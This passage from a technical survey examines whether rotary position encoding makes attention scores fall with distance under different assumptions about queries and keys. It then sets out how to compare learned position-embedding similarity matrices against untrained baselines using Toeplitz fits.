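The RoFormer bound leaves both the order and the sign of the scores open. Whether a score falls with distance therefore depends on the query and the key, which supply the amplitudes and phases in the sum

score = Σ A_m cos(ω_m Δ + φ_m)

Papers that disagree about decay usually agree on this formula and make different assumptions about A_m and φ_m.

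### Aligned queries and keys

Barbero and colleagues plotted the simplest aligned case, in which every query and key is all ones, and the scores fell with distance, as the distance curve g(Δ) requires. They consider constant queries and keys unrealistic, since working models rarely have them.

Loveland and colleagues obtain the same curve from a weaker assumption. Let ρ_m be the average dot product of query and key within slice m before rotation, and let ρ be the total over all slices. Their theorem requires ρ to be positive and the ρ_m to be about equal. After the usual division by the square root of the head width d, the average score is then about

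(ρ / √d) · g(Δ)

so it falls roughly logarithmically at distances well above 1 and well below the base. Individual pairs may be misaligned, as long as the average alignment is positive and evenly spread over the slices.

For the average score to fall like g(Δ), the alignment must be spread evenly across the slices as well as being positive in total. If all the positive alignment were in slices with frequencies below 0.001, the average score at distance 100 would still be at least 99.5% of its starting value. If it were all in the fastest slice, the score would oscillate with a period of about six tokens.

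The formula also leaves out the sine terms, which matter when keys tend to lie to one side of the queries. Loveland and colleagues argue that these terms only shift the average score by a constant. This holds if the sine coefficients are also evenly spread. With base 10,000, the sine terms then add about 0.17 times the sum of their coefficients at distance 100 and 0.16 times at distance 1,000. But for a single slow slice with a frequency of 0.001 and a positive coefficient, the sine term rises for about 1,570 tokens. If that coefficient is more than about a quarter of ρ, the average score is higher at distance 500 than at distance 0.

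To check the theorem, Loveland and colleagues generated 1,000 graphs from each of three families, wrote them out as sequences, and assigned queries and keys that met the assumption. Attention similarity fell by up to 50% as connected nodes moved further apart. The simulation confirms the calculation, but it can't support the assumption, because they chose the vectors to meet it. The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. They passed the scores through a sigmoid, which maps every positive score to a value between 0.5 and 1, so the result can't fall by more than 50% while the score stays positive.

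Loveland and colleagues also tested a trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on graphs written out as text, asking it for the most common label among a node's neighbours. The relevant tokens ranked lower in attention the further away they were, and their ranks fell faster with distance when the model answered wrongly. However, they examined only the quarter of heads with the highest scores before rotation, which favours heads whose queries and keys are already aligned.

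### A positive average in a trained model

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, start from an average that one can measure. Their "intrinsic distance bias" is, up to a constant factor, the average score between two positions over all the content that could occur there. They write this average as proportional to

μ Σ cos(ω_m Δ) + ν Σ sin(ω_m Δ)

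where μ and ν summarize the cosine and sine coefficients of the queries and keys, and may vary with the positions. If μ stays above some positive number c, and the sizes of μ and ν stay below some number C, they prove that near positions have a higher average score than very distant ones, provided that the base and the head width are large enough.

Both conditions on distance are extreme. The paper multiplies every angle by 2π to simplify the algebra. With ordinary rotary angles and a base of 500,000, the theorem compares distances of about 6 to 21 tokens with distances of more than 3.1 million tokens, and it doesn't cover the distances in between.

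For the base to be "large enough", the proof also requires it to exceed e^(128C/c). C can't be smaller than c, so the base must exceed e^128, which is more than 10^55. To check their assumptions, Wang and colleagues measured μ and ν in layer 15 of a 7-billion-parameter rotary model, at distances up to 65,536. The smallest μ was about 1.07, and ν reached about 25 in size. With these values, the proof needs a base of roughly 10^1,299. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this model, although its conclusion may still be true for it.

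Their direct measurement is better evidence. Using text from books, they sampled 10,000 pairs of scores, one from tokens at most 100 positions apart and the other from tokens 10,000 to 10,100 apart. The near score was higher by 4.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.85. In the softmax, a lead of 4.1 gives a key about 60 times the weight. This model gives nearby tokens higher scores, but the near and far pairs contained different words, and nearby words are more likely to be related. The weights were also trained, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the rotary formula.

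Wang and colleagues also prove that, for any two fixed distances, the difference in bias depends almost entirely on the difference in μ when the base and head width are large enough. This fits the flatter distance curve of a larger base. They further prove that the bias repeatedly returns to clearly positive and clearly negative values at extremely long distances. The second proof assumes that μ stays positive at all long distances, so the average cosine part must change sign whenever the plain sum of cosines does. The measurements can't show whether this happens at the longest distances, because they stop at 65,536 and the smooth distance curve for base 500,000 turns negative only near 308,000.

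### Independent random vectors

Barbero and colleagues also considered queries and keys whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their Proposition 3.2 states that the expected score is zero at every distance. For independent vectors, the average of the dot product is the dot product of the averages. If R is the rotation for the distance in question, this gives

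E[q · Rk] = E[q] · R E[k]

and both averages on the right are zero. When they repeated their plot with Gaussian vectors instead of vectors of ones, the decline disappeared.

The spread of the scores also stays the same at every distance, which an average of zero alone would not guarantee. Rotating a standard Gaussian vector produces another standard Gaussian vector, and the rotated key is still independent of the query, so the score has exactly the same distribution at distance 5,000 as at distance 0. With a head width of 128, its standard deviation is about 11.3 at every distance, or 1 after dividing by √d.

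The scores of a single random query-key pair can still fall for hundreds of tokens by chance, which looks like decay. This happens because scores at nearby distances are correlated. Over many random pairs, the correlation between the scores at two distances t apart is exactly g(t). With base 10,000 and a wide head, this is 0.97 for neighbouring distances and 0.44 for distances 100 apart. Showing that there is no trend therefore requires averaging over many pairs.

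For independent queries and keys, the expected score is the rotary score of the average query and the average key, even when those averages aren't zero. If every coordinate has a mean of 1, for example, the expected score is d · g(Δ), and the decline returns. Averages that point in other directions can produce curves that rise or oscillate. The Gaussian result thus depends on the distribution being centred on zero, an assumption that fits many trained heads poorly.

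### A key for every distance

Barbero and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 states that for any nonzero query and any distance r, some key receives its largest softmax value at that distance. One can build such a key by copying the query and turning each slice forward by the angle r · ω_m, much as Zhu and colleagues did with sinusoidal position vectors. The slices all match only at distance r, where the score is the squared length of the query.

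In a head with frequencies 1 and 0.1, the query (1, 0, 1, 0) and r = 3 give the key (cos 3, sin 3, cos 0.3, sin 0.3), or about (−0.99, 0.14, 0.96, 0.30). The phases are then −3 and −0.3 radians.

| Distance | Slice with ω = 1 | Slice with ω = 0.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.99 | 0.96 | −0.03 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
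| 6 | −0.99 | 0.96 | −0.03 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.79 |

The score rises from −0.03 at distance 0 to 2 at distance 3, the highest score that vectors of these lengths can reach. In a heatmap of the unrotated vectors, this query and key would look almost unrelated. The slower slice makes the next peak, around distance 9, slightly lower.

The proposition shows that the formula doesn't force scores to fall, but not how often such keys occur in a trained model, where the same weights have to produce keys for every token in the vocabulary.

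### Opposed queries and keys

If a query and a key point in opposite directions in every slice, the score starts negative. If the amplitudes are also equal, the score rises toward zero as the distance curve falls.

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this arrangement in Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. Before rotation, the keys in a head form a tight cluster away from the origin, and the queries form another, generally on the opposite side. In Llama 3, a single direction accounts for more than 75% of a cluster's total squared length on average. The average similarity between queries and keys is negative, which contradicts the assumption of positive alignment.

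Wertheimer and colleagues found that, within the training length, rotation lowered the average query–key similarity in these models even further. The average rose only when the texts were longer than those in training, beyond about 8,000 tokens for Llama 3 and Gemma and 2,000 for OLMo.

The reason may be that the clusters are not directly opposite each other. Their average similarity is only slightly negative, so a typical angle is a little over 90 degrees. Consider a slice with frequency 0.001, amplitude 1 and a phase of 100 degrees. It contributes −0.17 at distance zero, falls to −1 at about 1,400 tokens, and only then begins to rise. Its score does fall with distance at first, but it moves away from zero, whereas the usual account of decay has scores shrinking toward zero. (Wertheimer and colleagues average over all pairs in texts of a given length, so their measurements don't give the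 score at each distance.)

In these heads, a key can receive attention without being aligned with the query. The first token's key is unusually short, so its dot product with any query is close to zero. Most other keys have negative products, so the first token receives much of the attention by default. A relevant key that is roughly perpendicular to the query also has a product near zero, so it can receive attention too. The distance curve assumes perfect alignment, so it may be unreliable even for the pairs that matter most.

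Wertheimer and colleagues averaged each key's dot product with all later queries in Llama 3, and the most recent keys still scored higher than those in the middle of the text. On texts longer than the training length, the clusters spread out and overlapped, more pairs had large positive products, and the first token's share of attention fell toward zero. They attribute the failure of rotary models on long texts to this loss of attention to the first token.

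### Similar keys against random keys

Attention depends on how keys compare with one another, so the scores can all fall without doing harm. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* therefore examines the difference between the expected score of a similar key and that of a random key.

The paper assumes that all coordinates of the query q and the random key k are independent and have the same distribution, with standard deviation σ. The similar key is q + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero. Write u for the mean of each coordinate. If the noise is also independent of q, it contributes nothing on average, and the similar key's expected score is that of q with a rotated copy of itself:

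2(σ² + u²) Σ cos(ω_m Δ)

The random key's expected score comes from the means alone:

2u² Σ cos(ω_m Δ)

Subtracting a random key's average score from a similar key's leaves 2σ² Σ cos(ω_m Δ), which equals dσ² · g(Δ). The similar key's average advantage therefore follows the distance curve exactly, whatever the mean. Where the sum of cosines is negative, a random key scores higher on average than a similar one.

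The advantage stays positive throughout a text only if the sum does not fall below zero at any distance up to the text's length. The paper uses a numerical search to find the smallest base that meets this requirement. The table compares these bases with 1.62 times the length, the minimum base for the smooth distance curve.

| Context length | Minimum base in the paper | Minimum for the smooth curve |
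|---|---|---|
| 1k | 4,300 | 1,700 |
| 4k | 27,000 | 6,600 |
| 32k | 640,000 | 53,000 |
| 128k | 7.8 million | 213,000 |
| 1M | 510 million | 1.7 million |

The gap is large because the actual sum ripples, and a dip below zero at one distance is enough to violate the requirement. The gap widens for longer texts because they contain more distances at which this can happen. A few isolated dips seem unlikely to make a model fail on a whole text.

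The average advantage can become too small to be useful well before it turns negative. With Gaussian vectors centred on zero and a head width of 128, the advantage is 128σ² · g(Δ), while a random key's score has a standard deviation of about 11.3σ². With base 10,000, the advantage falls to one standard deviation at a distance of about 2,500 tokens, although the smooth curve stays positive until about 6,200.

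The researchers tested the theoretical minimum base by fine-tuning Llama2-7B on texts of 32,000 tokens with various bases. Perplexity hardly changed, but accuracy on Long-eval, which asks about one sentence among many similar ones, fell sharply when the base was below the minimum. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very low accuracy. With a base of only 500, a fine-tuned model kept a low perplexity at 128,000 tokens but could not retrieve information from texts of even 1,000.

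They also trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch with a base of 100 and a context of 4,096 tokens. It could retrieve information only from roughly the last 500 tokens, and this range grew when they raised the base to 10,000 and fine-tuned the model on longer texts.

These experiments support the claim that a small base limits retrieval, but the exact minimum base is less certain. With a base of 100, the cosine sum turns negative at about 60 tokens, but the model retrieved from about eight times that distance. Llama 2 has a base of 10,000, while the minimum in the table for its training length of 4,096 is 27,000. According to the paper, the limit isn't strict, because stacked layers can pass information along in several steps.

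Defining a similar key as the query plus noise is also questionable, because such a key would lie in the query cluster, and Wertheimer and colleagues found that keys form a separate cluster. In their models, a relevant key differs from an irrelevant one in how far it departs from the other keys, so the relevant key's advantage could follow a different curve.

### Long texts and chance

Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that rotary attention eventually loses any preference for nearby tokens. Their analysis considers only the length of the text, not its content. They prove that as the length grows, the probability that attention fails to favour a nearer position over a much more distant one approaches 0.5. A key that scores higher than another at one position may also score lower than it at a different position,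 again with a probability approaching 0.5.

Wu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, call the assumptions behind this and other earlier analyses restrictive. They say these proofs rely on particular distributions of queries and keys, or on amplitudes that vary regularly from slice to slice.

When the query and key are fixed and the distance between them is random, a slice that makes many turns within the text contributes positive and negative amounts about equally often. The sum of many such slices behaves like normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. If the text grows while the base stays the same, more slices make many turns, until the whole score behaves like noise and either of two distant positions is about equally likely to score higher.

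A limit of this kind doesn't determine the length at which the preference disappears. With a large base, many slices barely turn even in a long text, so how close a head is to the limit depends on how much of its amplitude is in these slow slices. Raising the base keeps more slices nearly still. Du and colleagues prove that this makes tokens easier to distinguish but positions harder, since a slice that barely turns can't separate neighbouring positions.

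Wu and colleagues show that, for any fixed query and key in a text of limited length, the fast slices' combined contribution has a mean close to zero and a variance close to half the sum of those slices' squared amplitudes. The mean and variance are taken over all distances in the text. The permitted error determines how fast a slice must turn to count as fast.

The same calculation applies to the difference between two keys' scores. Suppose the slow slices give the relevant key a steady lead of 1. If U_H for the difference is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the keys' order reverses at about 8% of distances. If U_H is 3, the order reverses at about 32%. Without a lead from the slow slices, the figure is 50%, as in Du and colleagues' limit.

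Fast slices also make a score change noticeably from one position to the next. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every division of amplitude between fast and slow slices leads to frequent reversals, insensitivity to a one-token shift, or both once the text is long enough. In tests on 49 task settings, reversals were the main weakness in reasoning tasks and insensitivity the main one in retrieval tasks. Rescaling the fast slices without retraining improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These best-case gains suggest that the balance between fast and slow slices affects what a model can do.

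### What to measure in a particular head

The same formula produces falling, level or rising scores for different vectors, so a decline in a trained head depends on the weights that produced its queries and keys. Defenders of the decay claim can fairly object to using Gaussian vectors as a model of a trained head, because real queries and keys are neither random nor chosen by an adversary. Measurements by Wang and colleagues and by Wertheimer and colleagues both show an advantage for nearby tokens. But defenders who rely on this objection give up the claim that decay is built in.

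To test whether a head's queries and keys give falling scores, one can hold their content fixed and change only the distance. After excluding the unusual first token, one averages the head's unrotated queries and, separately, its unrotated keys. One then plots the rotary score of the two averages against the distance Δ. Because the dot product is linear, this curve is exactly the average score over all query-key pairs if every pair were Δ tokens apart. The same words contribute at every distance, so the greater similarity of nearby words can't make the curve fall. If the diagonal averages of the actual score matrix fall with distance but this curve doesn't, the decline probably comes from the text.

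An average can hide large differences between pairs. To check for these, one can sample pairs, recompute each one's score at short distances (say 1 to 100) and long ones (10,000 to 10,100), and count how many score higher on average at the short distances. A share near 100% means that almost every pair scores higher at short distances, while a share near 50% means that the head has no general tendency either way. Wu and colleagues' diagnostic tool shows that such recalculations need no further runs of the model.

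The pairs that receive the most attention are worth counting separately, but choosing them by their actual scores would bias the count. Each pair would be included partly because its score happened to be high at its actual distance. Choosing pairs by features of the text, such as repeated names, avoids this bias.

The table lists the results by assumption.

| Assumption about queries and keys | Effect of distance | Who shows it |
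|---|---|---|
| All coordinates equal to 1 | The score follows the distance curve | Barbero and colleagues, in a plot |
| Average alignment is positive and equal across slices | The average score falls about logarithmically at distances well above 1 and well below the base | Loveland and colleagues |
| μ is positive, and μ and ν are bounded | Near positions score higher on average than extremely distant ones, for an enormous base | Wang and colleagues |
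| Independent standard Gaussian vectors | None: the average is zero and the distribution stays the same | Barbero and colleagues for the average; the rest follows from symmetry under rotation |
| Key chosen to suit the query | The score can peak at any distance | Barbero and colleagues |
| Exactly opposed vectors with equal amplitudes | The score rises toward zero while the distance curve falls | Follows from the formula |
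| Separate clusters in trained models, slightly opposed on average | Rotation lowers average similarity within the training length; the average rises in longer texts | Wertheimer and colleagues |
| Independent coordinates; similar key equals query plus noise | The similar key's average advantage follows the distance curve | *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* |
| Content set aside, text length grows without limit | The preference for nearer positions approaches chance | Du and colleagues |
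| Any fixed query and key, fast slices only | The contribution fluctuates around zero | Wu and colleagues |

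## Comparing a measured matrix with an untrained baseline

To find out what training contributed to a similarity matrix, one can compute the same matrix for an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show why this comparison matters. They broke down the activations of Pythia language models, and of copies with random weights, into simpler features. In many settings, the features from both received similar scores on standard measures of interpretability. The researchers argue that randomized baselines should be routine.

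### The procedure

1. Compute the matrix that the encoding formula gives for the same positions, width and base. (A learned position table has no formula, so this step drops out.)
2. Compute the measured matrix again in a model with the same architecture and random weights, taking the same vectors from the same layer.
3. Repeat both measurements on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.
4. Fit the closest Toeplitz matrix to each result by averaging along the diagonals.
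5. Look at the residual, which is the measured matrix minus its Toeplitz fit.
6. Attribute to training only what the trained matrix has and the baselines lack.

Steps 2 and 3 produce four matrices:

| Weights | Tokens | What can shape the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | The formula and the mask |
| Random | Real text | The same, plus repeated words |
| Trained | Random | The formula, the mask and whatever the weights have learned about position |
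| Trained | Real text | All of these, plus the similarity of neighbouring words |

The first and third rows are the best pair to compare for isolating learned effects of position. However, a trained model may behave oddly on random tokens because they are unlike anything in its training data, so a band that disappears on random tokens did not necessarily come from the text.

The baseline should include several random models, because random matrices vary. With 19 of them, another untrained model would have a 5% chance of scoring higher than all of them on a given measure. The random weights should have the same scale as the model's initial weights. Since training usually changes that scale, a useful extra baseline shuffles the entries within each trained weight matrix, which preserves their scale but destroys their arrangement.

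### A Toeplitz fit by hand

An untrained model with a causal mask and no position encoding provides a small example. With uniform attention and independent values, its outputs at positions i and j have the cosine similarity √(i/j) mentioned earlier, where i comes before j and positions count from 1. For four positions, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
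| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The three values at distance 1 average 0.80, and the two at distance 2 average 0.64. The first row of the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix is therefore 1.00, 0.80, 0.64, 0.50.

Wennberg and Henter define the Toeplitz fit as

R² = 1 − RSS / TSS

RSS is the sum of the squared residuals, and TSS is the sum of the squared differences between the entries and their overall mean. In this example RSS is 0.0433 and TSS is 0.4702, so R² is 0.91. Without the main diagonal, RSS stays the same but TSS drops to 0.1923, and R² falls to 0.77.

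Even 0.77 is inflated by the table's small size. In a symmetric 4 × 4 table of independent random numbers, the mean fit without the main diagonal is 0.40, because three averages summarize only six values. With 512 positions, the same baseline is 0.004.

The residuals at distance 1 are −0.09, 0.02 and 0.07, and those at distance 2 are −0.06 and 0.06. They rise along each diagonal from the start of the text to the end, which is typical of the causal mask. Other causes produce different patterns, such as stripes from unusual vectors at a few positions or irregular speckle from differences in content between tokens.

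### Random vectors and the main diagonal

A table of independent random position vectors has no positional structure, yet its Toeplitz fit can be high. The following calculation shows why. Suppose that the table has n rows and d columns, and that its entries have mean zero and variance 1. The dot product of a row with itself is then about d, while the dot products of different rows scatter around zero with variance d. The main diagonal makes up 1/n of the matrix, so it adds about d²/n to the variance of the entries, and the scatter adds about d. A Toeplitz matrix can reproduce the main diagonal but almost none of the scatter, so

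R² ≈ (d²/n) / (d²/n + d) = d / (n + d)

BERT's position table has 512 rows and 768 columns. An untrained table of that size has a baseline R² of 0.60, so measuring 0.60 is not evidence of training. The baseline is the same for cosine similarity, but it falls to 0.004 when the main diagonal is left out.

The baseline also depends on the model. ALBERT's position vectors have only 128 dimensions, so its baseline is 0.20. An R² of 0.60 would be far above chance for an ALBERT table but would only match chance for a BERT table.

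### Constant diagonals in learned position tables

A sinusoidal table is fixed, so its R² is 1 both before and after training. All 393,216 numbers in BERT's table start out random, and training can set each of them freely. Constant diagonals away from the main one are therefore a result of training in BERT, whereas the original transformer has them by construction.

Wennberg and Henter mainly compare BERT base, RoBERTa base, ALBERT base version 1 and ALBERT xxlarge version 2. They also plotted other versions of these models and ELECTRA, and found similar structure in all of them. The diagonals were more constant in RoBERTa and ELECTRA than in BERT, which was trained on texts longer than 128 tokens only in the last 10% of its training. In the versions of BERT that distinguish capital letters, positions 385 to 512 had a uniform colour. They take this as a sign that the vectors for these positions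 are almost completely untrained.

R² rose along with benchmark scores from version 1 of ALBERT to version 2. The random baseline can't explain this rise, because it depends only on the table's dimensions. The full-matrix R² could still have risen because the main diagonal grew relative to the other entries, and only recomputing R² without the diagonal would rule this out. The diagonal probably isn't the whole explanation, because the heatmaps also have visible bands away from it.

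Wennberg and Henter also took rows at five positions from each of ALBERT's first-layer score matrices and aligned them on the main diagonal. The curves were similar at all five positions, as expected if the weights nearly commute with a shift in position, although some heads showed little sensitivity to position. A baseline for repeating this test should keep the trained position table and use new random query and key weights, because a smooth table can produce partly constant diagonals even with random weights.

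Wennberg and Henter also tested whether a Toeplitz matrix can replace the position vectors. They replaced all of ALBERT's position vectors with their average, added a learned Toeplitz matrix to each head's scores, and fine-tuned the model on each task. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 83.8 with the original vectors, 78.8 without them and 81.6 with the Toeplitz matrices. On SST-2, a sentiment test, the three figures were 92.9, 85.1 and 86.0. The Toeplitz matrices recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on MNLI and about an eighth on SST-2. Wennberg and Henter suggest that the recovery was incomplete because ALBERT had learned its other weights alongside ordinary position vectors.

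Shifting the position numbers can still affect a model whose similarity matrix has near-constant diagonals. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* reports that models with learned position vectors perform poorly on sentences when those numbers are shifted.

### What the learned tables contain

In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) plotted cosine similarities for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the sinusoidal table. GPT-2 and the sinusoidal table had clear periodic patterns. In BERT, nearby positions were similar, but the plot had no recognizable long-range pattern and a visible break at position 128. To explain the differences between BERT and RoBERTa, they trained a simplified RoBERTa with small batches and short texts. Its heatmap resembled BERT's but had no break at 128, which supports the view that the break comes from BERT's two-stage training.

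They also tested how well a linear model could recover a position's number from its vector and tell which of two positions comes first. The last row of the table was calculated for comparison.

| Position vectors | Average error in position | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Sinusoidal | 0.0 | 5.08% |
| Guessing (the middle position, or either order) | 128 | 50% |

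Wang and Chen go too far in concluding that BERT's table contains almost no information about absolute position, because BERT's error is only about a quarter of what always guessing the same value would give.

Later work helps explain why the similarity matrices of learned tables have constant diagonals. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, found that the position vectors of BERT and ALBERT typically use under 10% of the available dimensions, whereas random vectors would spread over all of them. A few slow rotations dominate those dimensions. Each rotation adds a cosine of the distance between positions to the dot product, so training produces something close to the sinusoidal formula, with fewer frequencies.

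GPT-2's position vectors form a kind of helix, as *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) confirms from earlier work. A helix is a case where the choice of similarity measure matters. Take the simplest one, with position i at (cos ωi, sin ωi, ci). The dot product of positions i and j is

cos ω(i − j) + c²ij

The second term isn't constant along the diagonals, so the matrix isn't Toeplitz. But the squared distance between the two points is

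2 − 2 cos ω(i − j) + c²(i − j)²

which depends only on i − j. If a learned table has a mediocre R², it is worth repeating the fit on squared distances before concluding that the structure is irregular.

### Measurements during training

A model's own starting table is the best baseline, because everything except the training is the same. Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, saved snapshots of the position table while training an 89-million-parameter model on short stories. As training went on, values at neighbouring positions became correlated, and similarity fell more gradually away from the main diagonal. A random table of the same size, with 256 positions and a width of 512, already has an R² of 0.67 when the main diagonal is included, so most of these changes would be hard to see in an ordinary R².

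Short training may leave a position table close to its random baseline. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) compares a pretrained BERT with one that started from random weights, after training both for three passes over 67,349 short sentences. For each position, the paper takes pairs of other positions and counts how often the one closer in the text has the more distant vector. This happened in 25.4% of cases for the pretrained model and 48.2% for the one that started from random weights, compared with about 50% for random vectors. The count covers only 128 positions, and BERT did most of its original training on sequences of that length, so the pretrained model's figure may be higher across all 512 positions.

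Another of Cirrincione's comparisons shows how a baseline can mislead. Cirrincione measures the "stress" of an encoding, the mismatch between the distances separating its position vectors and the statistical differences between the words at those positions. The sinusoidal vectors have a stress of 272. After multiplication by BERT's query and key weights, the stress was near zero in every layer of the model trained from scratch but reached about 5,000 in one layer of the pretrained model. Cirrincione takes this to mean that the untrained weights leave the geometry undistorted, while that pretrained layer reorganizes it.

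But stress also changes when all the vectors get longer or shorter. If the query and key weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, as BERT's position table does, they shrink the sinusoidal vectors to about 0.31 of their length. This alone cuts the calculated stress to about 20, which is hard to distinguish from zero on an axis that reaches 5,000. Stretching the vectors to about four times their length would produce the peak without changing their arrangement. The Toeplitz fit and cosine similarity avoid this problem because neither changes when all the vectors are multiplied by the same number.

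The size of the starting values can also affect what a model learns. *Learning interpretable positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization* (2024) used a task set on a two-dimensional grid, so the correct position structure was known. Tables that started with small values could recover it, and models whose tables came closer to that structure generalized better. If a trained table has no visible structure, the task may not need any, or large starting values may have prevented the model from learning it.

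### Bands from the causal mask

Leaving out the main diagonal solves the problem with random position tables, but it doesn't remove the effect of the causal mask. In the uniform-attention example, output i is the average of i independent vectors. If each vector has length 1, the average has length about 1/√i. Outputs i and j, with i < j, share the first i vectors, so their dot product is about i/(ij) = 1/j. Dividing this by the two lengths gives a cosine similarity of about √(i/j).

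In a long window, the calculated Toeplitz fit of this matrix is about 0.65, with or without the main diagonal. A model with no training and no position encoding can therefore score well above the baseline for random vectors. The difference is visible in the residual. At distance 50 in a 500-token text, the similarity rises from 0.14 for the first pair to 0.95 for the last, around a diagonal average of 0.85. Another check is to plot each entry against the ratio i/j instead of the distance. If uniform averaging under the mask produces the pattern, all the points fall on one curve.

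Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy observed this effect in actual models in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025). They trained small six-layer transformers with a causal mask and no position encoding on four tasks that require knowledge of order, such as reversing a string of digits. They compared the attention outputs at different positions using an adjacency score, which measures how often, across all pairs of positions earlier than a given one, the nearer of the two is more similar to it. Random matrices score about 0.5.

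| Task | Untrained, layer 1 | Untrained, layer 6 | Trained, layer 1 | Trained, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Reversing digits | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Finding a digit's place | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Identifying a reordering | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Training weakened the band in all four tasks, but without the untrained scores, the trained ones would look like strong evidence of learning. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the models keep the pattern in early layers, where they need positional information, and gradually discard it in later ones. Subtracting the baseline from the trained matrix can therefore be misleading, because training can change the mask's pattern as well as add a learned one.

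The adjacency score depends only on which similarity is larger. A Toeplitz matrix whose entries decrease steadily away from the diagonal and the matrix of √(i/j) both score exactly 1, so the score can't distinguish a band produced by a formula from one produced by the mask.

The band depends on the size of the random weights. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the untrained models scored 0.97 in the first layer, but with 0.2 they scored 0.55. This is probably because larger weights produce more varied attention scores, so each output depends on a few tokens instead of an average of many. A baseline with unrealistically large weights would therefore hide the mask's effect and make a trained model's band look learned.

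The baseline also depends on which vectors one compares. The formula √(i/j) applies to attention outputs. In most transformers, the next step adds each output to the token's own vector, which is usually unlike its neighbours'. If the values are the token vectors themselves, the similarity of the 10th and 20th positions is 0.71 before this addition and 0.08 after it. Averaging the outputs a second time, without adding the tokens' own vectors, raises the similarity from 0.71 to 0.95, because early tokens count more with each round. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that this growing influence of early tokens counteracts the decay that rotary encoding can produce within a layer.

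The calculation assumes that the values are unrelated, which is roughly true of token embeddings even after training. According to *Representational Capacity* (2026), their cosine similarities cluster tightly near zero, with a slight positive shift. Averaging magnifies such a shift because it cancels the unrelated parts of the vectors and leaves the common part. If the values had an average similarity of 0.05, the similarity between the 10th and 20th outputs would rise from 0.71 to 0.82.

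Removing the mask tests directly whether it is responsible. Zuo and colleagues found no band in a transformer with ordinary unmasked attention, before or after training, even though that model had learned position vectors. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) also removes the mask, to separate its contribution to the effects of absolute position in rotary models from that of the activations. Without the mask, every query attends to the same number of tokens, so the paper attributes any remaining effect to the activations. However, a model trained with a mask has never processed text without one, so some of the change may be a reaction to unfamiliar input. Running the same test on a model with random weights avoids this problem.

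## Judging diagonal patterns in trained rotary models

A bright diagonal in a head of a trained rotary model comes from both the formula and the weights. It appears at the offset where the waves in the score add up, and that offset depends on the fixed frequencies and the learned amplitudes and phases.

### Heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* studies heads whose attention concentrates on one diagonal, a fixed number of places below the main one. For each head and offset, the researchers averaged the attention weight between a token and the token that many places before it, leaving out the first four positions, which attract unusually large weights. They used 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a set of long-text tasks, cut to 6,000 tokens each, and selected heads where this average was at least 0.1. That threshold is more than 80 times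 the score of a head that spread its attention evenly, which would be about 0.0012 at offset 0.

All three models in the study (Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) have such heads. In Qwen2.5, 86 of the 784 heads pass the threshold at offset 1. Fewer heads pass at larger offsets. At offset 4, one head passes in Gemma, one in Llama 3 and three in Qwen2.5.

The researchers then replaced the prompts with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and most of the diagonals remained. In Gemma, the score of head 7 in layer 0 rose from 0.904 to 0.999. The paper lists up to three heads per offset for each model, and only one of the 38 entries fell below half its score on real text. At offset 1, eight of the nine entries rose, perhaps because random tokens contain fewer meaningful words that draw attention elsewhere. At offsets 3 and 4, eight of the eleven fell, so these weaker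 diagonals may depend partly on the text.

### Why the scores are almost Toeplitz

If all of a head's queries are identical and all of its keys are identical, its score matrix is exactly Toeplitz, because the amplitudes and phases are the same for every pair of tokens. The selected heads come close to this. For each head, the researchers put the unrotated queries of a text into a matrix and calculated the share of its total squared size that lies along one direction, then did the same for the keys. In each model, the average share over the selected heads was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both. For the activations from which these heads compute their queries and keys, the share was only 0.17 to 0.46.

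A share near 1 doesn't guarantee constant diagonals, because vectors along the same line can still differ in length or point in opposite directions. If query i has length c_i and key j has length d_j, and they otherwise share their directions, the score is

c_i · d_j · f(i − j)

where f is the curve for vectors of length 1. The researchers therefore measured the lengths too, and found that they typically varied by 12% or less. Differences in query length make whole rows sharper or flatter without moving their peaks. Differences in key length can make one key score higher than its neighbour.

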